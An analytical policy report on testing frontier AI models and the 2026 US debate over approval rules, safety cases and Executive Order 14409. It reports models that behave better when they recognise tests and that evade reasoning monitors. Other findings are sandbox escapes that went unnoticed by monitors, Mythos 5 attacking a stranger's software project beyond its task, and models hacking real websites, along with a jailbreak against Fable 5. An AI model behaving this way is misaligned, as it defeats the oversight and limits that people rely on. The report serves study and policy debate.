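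OpenAI's own test had produced very different results for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described a new evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. In AISI's scenarios, the newer model had the higher rate, at 32% against 7% for the older one. The tests differed, and AISI's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results from its tools were fabricated. Still, a regulator who had seen only OpenAI's test would have had good reason to think the newer model much safer. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI expanded the card's section on the limits of the alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish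 reliability across settings.

### When a model recognizes the test

An AI model may behave better than usual when it recognizes a test, and this now complicates most tests of behavior. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the GPT-6.2 card, which reports more signs that the model recognized it was being evaluated than OpenAI had found in its predecessor. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

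In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's later models raised it much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the drop in attacks came from better behavior and how much from better recognition of tests.

Anthropic looks for signs that a model recognizes a test in its internal states as well as in its written reasoning. Investigators use tools that read those states and judge whether awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, they found this in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports these figures and criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed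 the model's behavior. The criticism is fair, because the 43% could include both cases in which the model behaved better than it otherwise would and cases in which it took more risks because nothing seemed real.

Another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), measured the effect directly but on a small scale, using a task that tempts a model to cheat by taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2, the general-release counterpart of Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut in 34% of runs. After the author added one line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days, on one task and with an unusually blatant hint, and calls it very tentative. If the effect were general, a tester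 whose purpose was obvious could underestimate the rate of cheating by a factor of about five.

Testers have partly relied on models' written reasoning to detect such effects, but this evidence is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are declining. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are declining faster than AISI had anticipated.

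*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, gives the main figures from AISI's tests. AISI asked models to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had only managed problems that would take about 6 minutes at most. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often they do this in ordinary use.

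In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. 凤凰网科技 notes that the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and that the model's safeguards were off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Monitoring is therefore still useful, but it may work less well with the next model, which is a problem for a developer that answers doubts about its tests by promising to monitor the model after release.

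### Why a failure proves more than a pass

One confirmed failure disproves the claim that a model never does something. Passing a test only puts an upper limit on how often the model is likely to do it under similar conditions. A model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test will look safer than it is, which makes a pass less informative and a failure more informative.

Failures also need interpretation. A model may break rules in an exercise because it thinks the people involved are simulated, and it might behave better toward real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such behavior as important evidence, and their reason is convincing: in the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked real people while calling them simulated. OpenAI has found that in 0.76% of its internal traffic, which is real work, models reasoned that they were in a simulation. It also matters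 which safeguards were on. A failure with safeguards off is a reason to examine those safeguards closely, but the finished product may still be safe enough.

This asymmetry affects who benefits from a given burden of proof. A government that must show danger before it can block a release may need only a few bad runs. Under an approval rule, the developer must show safety using passed tests, which are weaker evidence than failures, and it cannot realistically collect enough passes to address rare catastrophes. Its safety case would therefore need other evidence as well.

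Passing a test would be more informative if evaluators had earlier access to models and more time to test them. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 22 days before its release, and reported its first findings on October 30. On November 6 it received the versions that OpenAI was then considering for launch, and its final report was due a week later. This was long enough for OpenAI to fix a weakness and for SecureBio to check the fix, but a problem that took weeks to find, or that appeared only in the last version, could easily have been missed. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators as short of both time and money because of the pace of development and the soaring cost of computing power.

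Testers also need information that only developers have. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they could not have understood the July incident at all without the models' written reasoning. They suspect that Mythos 5's training favored whatever conclusions let it finish its task, but they lacked the data about its training to confirm this. They recommend that researchers who have that data investigate.

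Finally, the tests have to be safe to run. Axios reported that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test earlier in July. A rule that begins at release does not address this kind of harm. After its own incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations while it restricted internet access, set up live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests. By October 1 it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If an approval rule had required one of the paused tests, every new frontier model would have had to wait about two months.

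## What would a full argument that a system is safe contain?

A safety case sets out in writing a claim about what will not happen, evidence such as test results and inspection records, an argument that connects the two, and the use it covers, including who will have the system, for how long and with which safeguards. The argument is needed because test results alone do not justify release. If a model fails 200 questions about making pathogens, its developer still has to argue that the questions cover the hard parts of the work, that nobody could get better answers out of the model, and that customers will receive the version the testers examined. A good case for a chatbot on the developer's own servers does not cover publishing the same model's parameters, because users could then remove the safeguards.

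The method comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where an accident can kill many people, so engineers cannot wait to learn from one. Britain extended it to offshore oil and gas after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes the safety case, and a regulator decides whether to accept it. Regulators can instead give operators a list of required equipment and procedures, but this works badly when a technology is so new that nobody knows what the list should include.

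*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to AI. The developer first describes the decision it wants to justify and the whole system, including the people and software around the models. It then lists the specific catastrophic outcomes it must rule out, such as the model's parameters leaving the company's servers. Next it justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that business customers who retrain the model will follow the terms of service. Finally, it divides the system into smaller parts, such as one AI agent and the classifier that checks its output, and argues that these parts are unlikely to cause any of the listed outcomes, first alone and then in combination.

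They also recommend that someone write an opposing "risk case" arguing that the system is unsafe, so that reviewers can weigh the two. Auditors would keep checking an accepted safety case and could withdraw approval if new evidence undermined it.

### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds and expect developers to move from one to the next as models become more powerful.

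The simplest argument is inability, which holds that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. Experts list the strategies that an attacker or the model itself might use, then design proxy tasks that any model capable of those strategies could also do. The developer trains the model on examples of the tasks done well and, if the model still fails, concludes that it lacks the ability. The experts' list is the doubtful step, since attackers may think of a strategy or write a software add-on that the experts did not anticipate. Inability is also the first argument to fail as models improve, because it no longer holds once a model can do the tasks.

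A control argument is that the model could do harm if left alone, but the safeguards around it prevent it from doing so. This is harder to show for models that are better at evading safeguards.

A trustworthiness argument holds that the model could cause great harm but reliably behaves as intended. The developer has to show that good behavior in tests will continue in real use, including on rare inputs that no tester tried. It also has to rule out that the model is behaving well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought this would probably take fundamental research advances, and models' growing ability to recognize tests has since made it harder.

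The last kind is deference, in which people rely on AI advisers that judge the system to be safe. A mild form already exists. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports on its models, and before releasing its August 2026 report it had Claude Mythos 5 check the draft against internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the review took 24 minutes. Mythos 5 found the draft largely faithful but one section more reassuring than the full record supported, and Anthropic published the criticism. This was a useful check, but a deference argument first needs a trustworthiness argument for the adviser, and Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project during AISI's exercise in July.

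### A short safety case for one danger

Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model will not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. The argument covers six months of access through the company's own app and programming interface, with the model's parameters kept secret. In this example, "materially" means adding more than a 1 in 100,000 risk that some novice causes mass deaths during those six months.

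The shortest argument would be an inability argument, which claims that the system can't cause the harm in question, but this might not hold for the best current models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has said its models may give relevant attackers significant help. The case below therefore relies on safeguards.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Experts know which steps usually stop a novice | Histories of past weapons programs, and a second list drawn up independently | There is an easier route |
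| 2. With its safeguards working, the model adds little at those steps | A trial in which novices attempt harmless stand-ins for the laboratory work, half with the model and half with only the internet | Real attackers are more persistent than volunteers |
| 3. Attackers rarely get past the safeguards | Attacks by outside experts, and rewards for anyone who finds a way through | Someone finds a method and shares it |
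| 4. Nobody can reach the model without the safeguards | An audit of access by customers, staff, contractors and partners, and security tests against theft | The audit misses a route |
| 5. All this stays true for six months | Monitoring, and new tests after each update | New software makes the model more useful to attackers |

The fourth step is arguably the weakest, even though it involves the least biology. Experts can measure how often the safeguards fail by attacking them. An audit can show that every known route is protected, but it cannot rule out routes the company does not know about.

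Anthropic made this mistake. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's bioweapon classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms through which contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, and many of the vendors that vetted the contractors could not have screened out a would-be attacker.

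Anthropic later used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything these people had typed. It flagged 1,197 conversations. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse, so the gap probably did no harm. But in February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic published a risk report that rated the risk as very low and did not consider these platforms. The company has since raised that rating to low, and it now thinks it more likely that there are other gaps it does not know of.

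An invented example shows how much a doubt like this matters. Suppose the risk is 1 in a million if everyone has to go through the safeguards, and 1 in 1,000 if an unprotected route exists. If the developer is 95% sure that no such route exists, the overall risk is 0.95 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.05 × 1/1,000, or about 1 in 20,000. That is five times the limit, and almost all of it comes from doubt about the audit. Even perfect safeguards would not bring the risk below the limit unless the developer was also more than 99% sure of its audit.

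### The evidence that affirmative safety requires

A safety case is a format, and a lenient regulator could accept a weak one. The affirmative safety proposal from Wasil and colleagues specifies more of what regulators should demand. It would set limits on risk and require evidence that the developer understands its system, in addition to evidence that nothing has gone wrong so far. The paper quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, whose seals had shown damage on earlier flights. Feynman considered the damage a warning and didn't think the safe landings guaranteed future safety, because nobody fully understood what was happening.

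The technical evidence includes the usual tests of behavior. Wasil and colleagues would add "sandwiching" experiments, in which a novice trains a model by giving it feedback on a task, and an expert then checks whether the model has learned the task or just learned to tell the novice what the novice wants to hear. The novice stands in for the people who will have to supervise systems that know more than they do.

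One test of evidence about internal workings might give developers 100 models that answer a set of questions identically. Some always follow instructions, but an unknown number would stop if they inferred that nobody was paying attention. To pass, the developers would have to identify the deceptive models by examining their internals. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no finding from this kind of research that would meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety. Anthropic has since made progress by using such tools to look for signs that models are aware of being tested.

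Only the developer can supply most of the evidence about training. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that the system scoring its models during training sometimes had access to their written reasoning. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's estimates that this happened in 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. A model scored on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes monitors that read it less reliable. Outside testers could hardly have discovered the scoring system's access from the finished model.

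Wasil and colleagues would also ask for operational evidence about the company's information security, safety culture and ability to respond to an emergency. Anthropic's gap in contractor access was an operational failure that testing the model would not have revealed.

### Where to set the limit

A risk threshold defines "safe enough" as a test that a developer can pass or fail. Older industries require more severe harms to be less likely. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, uses a grid of five levels of likelihood and five of severity. AI has no agreed figures. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during the period of use, while Wasil and colleagues use 1 in 100,000 for several of the worst risks. Both figures are illustrations, but they differ by a factor of 100, even though Joshua Clymer and David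 Krueger co-wrote both papers.

Estimating such probabilities is no easier than choosing a limit. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report breaks down the risk that a well-resourced group creates and uses a new biological weapon much worse than COVID-19. It gives each such group a 1–10% chance of trying, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5–20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group. About ten such groups would produce the report's overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

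The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. The whole range would exceed a limit of 1 in 100,000 per decade, but the low end, 1 in 200,000 per year, would meet a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year. A regulator would also have to know how much of the danger the model adds. Mowshowitz thinks several of Anthropic's figures are too low, given the history of state weapons programs and accidental releases.

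OpenAI and Anthropic mostly avoid this problem by using capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do. These are easier to test, but whether a model crosses one depends heavily on the wording. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. The Next Web reports that it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and that Anthropic considers its models to be below the new threshold. Those models might well have crossed the old threshold.

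Mowshowitz now expects companies to change a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed the threshold. He credits Anthropic and OpenAI with sensible release decisions so far, but argues that a commitment means little unless a company sometimes makes real sacrifices to keep it, and that the bar for loosening one while a decision is pending should be much higher. Under an approval rule with thresholds set by a regulator, the company would no longer decide whether to keep or change them.

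### Mathematical guarantees

Some researchers hope to replace much of this judgment with proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a general framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

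For an AI system that runs a chemical plant, the world model could consist of equations for temperature and pressure, and the specification could be that the pressure almost never exceeds a certain value. The verifier would have to prove this for every situation the equations allow, including ones that no tester tried. Such a proof would avoid the need for hundreds of thousands of trials without a failure. Wasil and colleagues note that people could also rely on a proof too complicated for them to follow, because checking a formal argument does not require understanding it.

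But the guarantee is only as good as the world model. The claim about novices and biological weapons would need a model that covers pathogens, laboratories and what people do with advice, and a specification that defines "materially help" for every possible conversation, and nobody has written either. Researchers have made more progress on proving that a system's output will not change when its input changes slightly, but an attacker can change the whole request. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues found few formal guarantees of any safety property for frontier models. For now, the approach suits narrow systems in well-understood surroundings better than general-purpose chatbots.

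### Company risk reports and their reviewers

Anthropic's risk reports resemble safety cases in form. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Its February 2026 successor, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), consists partly of numbered claims, starting with expectations based on experience with earlier models. The timing differs from that of a safety case under an approval rule, though. The pilot assessed models already on the market, and another report, published on August 14, describes the position on July 15. Anthropic did not need anyone to accept these reports before it released a model.

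The August report contains an explicit argument about misalignment, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions. Anthropic divides the risk into three classes: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in some. The risk in each class is the probability that the problem occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic defends eight claims, most of which are meant to show that these quantities are small. One is that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of the others would fail if this one did.

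Mowshowitz accepts the formula as a way to account for the risk but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. His main objection is to the claim that Anthropic has considered enough ways for a catastrophe to happen. Anthropic lists eight, such as a model copying itself out of the company, but ruling out all eight is only weak evidence that a catastrophe won't happen some other way. He also points out that Anthropic learned only in a later review that models in one of its evaluations had unintended internet access and had hacked real websites three times. Anthropic rates the overall misalignment risk as low, while he is inclined to call it medium. Neither rating has a strict definition, so it is hard to tell how far apart they are.

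METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of these reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low. But METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own evaluations and the experience since the model's release supported it.

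The August report claimed that AI had not yet doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a companion study put progress at roughly twice its earlier pace, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI. If AI accounts for most but not all of a doubling, its own contribution falls slightly short of the threshold, so METR's caution seems right.

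Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this conclusion on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. It is hard to tell how much METR influenced the statement, because Anthropic had already written in an earlier version of the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

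Readers have to take part of METR's work on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely. The terms of a smaller review in October had been tighter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. A regulator with a legal right to confidential data would not depend on such terms.

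Outside assessment has also begun at other companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents that developers use internally.

### What if nobody can make the case?

Developers may not yet be able to make a convincing case that the most capable systems are safe. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would work for very powerful AI. None got the top rating on all three. Anthropic's reports are long and candid, but informed readers still disagree about whether the risk is low.

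Some people, such as Miotti in 2023, take this as a reason to wait, and drug regulators do the same when trials are inconclusive. But waiting helps only if it produces the missing evidence. METR accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6 partly because of its own evaluations, which testers could have run before release, and partly because there were no public reports of the model automating research in any important field, which is evidence that could only come from use. An authority that insisted on an adequate case in February would have held back a model whose risk of this kind METR later judged to be very low.

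Delaying a release also does not remove the risks inside the company. The August report mentions Model 2, an internal system somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic uses Model 2 for its own work and has no plans to release it.

Others reply that even a partial case improves decisions, and there is good evidence for this. Anthropic published its reasoning about the staff survey, which allowed METR to criticize it. The February report was in writing, so it was later clear that the report had left out the contractor platforms. Mowshowitz writes that a METR staff member who examined Anthropic's internal monitoring found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. But a partial case can also give false reassurance. The rating of "very low" stood for about six months before Anthropic corrected it.

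The two replies support different rules. Under a disclosure or testing rule, a partial case is useful because outsiders can find its gaps while the developer remains free to release. Under an approval rule, a partial case fails unless the authority can narrow the stated use to what the evidence covers. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar with Mythos Preview when it delayed the general release and first gave the model to selected organizations to secure their software. A safety case for a limited release has fewer people and routes of access to account for, but it still has to account for all of them. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, which for about two weeks had given access to Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers.

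## Why did the White House consider a "proven safe" rule and then drop it?

Until the spring of 2026, the Trump administration opposed nearly all regulation of AI. In January 2025, the president signed an order against "barriers" to American leadership in AI, according to Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes*. That December, three days before he signed his order against state AI laws, he complained on social media about involving 50 states in "RULES and the APPROVAL PROCESS". National Law Review's *Trump's December Surprise Takes Aim at State AI Laws* (2025) reproduces the post. On March 20, 2026, the White House was still asking Congress to override state AI laws it considered too burdensome, according to Kim and O'Brien's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

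David Sacks, who had championed deregulation as the White House's "AI and crypto czar", left that post in late March. Tech Brew reports that chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent filled his role, and that both had a reputation for caring more about security. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to a few dozen organizations because the model could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software. The company predicted similar abilities would be widely available within a year, so officials could not rely on one company limiting access to its model.

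The government and Anthropic were already in conflict. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous lethal attacks and mass surveillance, the Defense Department labeled the company a supply-chain risk. That label, issued in March, barred its model from defense contracts.

The Commerce Department responded to Mythos by extending its voluntary testing. On May 5, its testing body, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine their models before release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, but CAISI has no power to block a release. Within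 days, CAISI's staff were told, without explanation, to take the announcement off the website, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

### Hassett's statement and its retraction

On May 6, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett told Fox Business that the White House was studying "possibly an executive order" on future models that might create vulnerabilities. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies would release these models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". MeriTalk reports that he expected the order to apply first to Mythos.

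Taken literally, this was an approval rule, but Hassett did not say who would judge the proof or how strong it had to be. He was also thinking of one danger, harm to American businesses or the government. Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* gives more of the interview, in which he spoke of testing Mythos to rule out such harm.

Hassett's colleagues began to distance themselves from his statement that night. Wiles wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" and that "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy" would drive safe deployment (Bloomberg Law, *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026)). The next day a senior White House official told Politico that Hassett's words had been "taken out of context a little bit", and that the White House wanted partnership with companies, not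 regulation (*White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026)). In context, his statement is more tentative, but he plainly made the comparison with drug approval himself.

Sacks, who still co-chaired a council of presidential advisers, argued that American labs were not the real issue. He said Chinese models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, so the United States should strengthen its computer systems now. Hassett soon told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs". Axios had reported this retraction by May 13, a week after the original remark.

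An approval rule was probably never close to adoption. Politico had reported on May 5 that the White House was considering a system that could require companies to go through the government before releasing models, so Hassett had not invented the idea. But the senior official said the people who were "very intent on government regulations" were a minority of one or two, and the draft that leaked later that month was entirely voluntary. Bessent also said publicly that week that the government would "make sure that things stay safe" (The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026)), which is compatible with any of the five kinds of rule.

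The rule also faced practical obstacles. According to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, CAISI had about 30 staff and had received $30 million since 2024, less than similar bodies in Canada or Singapore. Companies feared that an agency might approve a competitor's model weeks or months before theirs.

Some officials also wanted early access for intelligence purposes. One told Politico that part of the goal was to let the intelligence agencies study and exploit new models before Russia and China learned what the models could do. That requires early access but not proof that a model is safe, which may help explain why the White House kept early access after the retraction but dropped the idea of proof.

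### The signing that Trump called off

An order was ready by May 20, and the White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch Trump sign it the following afternoon. The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

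Sacks had called the president that morning. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an official as saying that Sacks did so "unbeknownst to anybody" and derailed the order. Another official said Sacks had supported the group's work and then changed his mind, according to a Politico report cited by The Daily Beast. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to *Washington Post* reporting cited in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026). Sacks reportedly passed on a concern from within the industry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system.

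The draft had been written to prevent that. It would have given the government access to certain models for 90 days before launch, but only if their developers agreed, and it expressly ruled out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing. Görgen points out that Trump's description of it as a "blocker" did not fit this text. That is right on paper, although 90 days is a long time in this industry. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accept that a company that took part would release its models later than one that did not. They also cite an analyst who observed that companies had recently released six models within three months, which CAISI might have struggled to review.

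TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) describes three camps in the White House at this point, one of which wanted lighter regulation to help the industry compete with China. Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without the order, the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms set case by case. They expected the White House to improvise under pressure after a serious cyber incident and overreach.

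### What Executive Order 14409 says

Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It is mostly about defending government networks and other important computer systems against AI-assisted attacks. Only Section 3 concerns the release of models.

The order directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark to test the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting other officials. The order does not state the threshold or, unlike California's law, mention computing power or revenue, so a developer cannot tell from the public text whether its model is covered.

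The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask the government whether a model it was building was covered, give the government access to the model, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive it early.

The access lasts up to 30 days. Under the order, this period ends when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of power grids or banks, although Fortune (2026) describes it as 30 days before broader release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before the public gets it, so a cautious government and a willing company could delay a public release for much longer than 30 days and still comply.

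Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Sacks praised the signed order for this (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026)). But the sentence limits only what officials can do under Section 3, and Section 5 preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. Those powers include export controls, which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

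| | Hassett, May 6 | Draft order, May 21 | Signed order, June 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Apparently compulsory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Time with the government | Until "proven safe" | 90 days | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| If safety is in doubt | The model waits | The developer may release | The developer may release |
| Kind of rule | Approval rule | Voluntary testing rule | Voluntary testing rule |

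The signed order is the mildest form of testing rule. It uses a benchmark to identify which models deserve attention but sets no pass mark for safety. President Biden's 2023 order at least required developers to report their test results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the signed order could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the problem.

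Its scope also leaves out most of the dangers people have in mind when they ask for proof of safety. The benchmark does not measure whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, whether it could speed up AI research beyond anyone's control, or whether it will obey its instructions. The doubtful model in this report's first example, which might help an attacker cause mass deaths, would fall outside the order unless it was also good at hacking. Even Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project during AISI's exercise in July depended only partly on hacking ability, because the model also had to disregard the limits of its task.

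### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive security work. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it, under export-control law, to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Officials had earlier asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according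 to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities, and the model wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

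Anthropic then tested whether eight other models could produce the same demonstration, and all of them could, including its own small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, removing Fable took almost nothing away from attackers. But the public knows of these tests mainly through Anthropic, which had an incentive to play down the problem. Officials may also have worried less about the particular flaws than about the bypass itself, since someone might adapt a method that works for a minor task to a serious one. Anthropic concedes that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and it argued that a standard under which one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would halt new releases across the industry.

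The government relented in stages. On June 26 it let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, more than 100 companies and federal agencies by Bove's count. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day, nineteen days after the letter.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is the fullest public account of what the company provided in between. Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with officials and trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the safeguards. Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, reporting serious jailbreaks quickly, contributing staff and computing power to joint research, and working toward a common industry standard.

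None of this proves that Fable was safe, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for such proof. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, and the commitments concern Anthropic's future conduct. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were that good, it is hard to see which technical finding justified the ban or which one ended it. Anthropic does not say whether the government made the four commitments a condition for lifting the controls.

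Lutnick wrote on X that Commerce had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted by GovConWire). Three days later Sriram Krishnan, the White House's departing AI adviser, told the *Financial Times*, "There will not be an FDA for AI" (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*).

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

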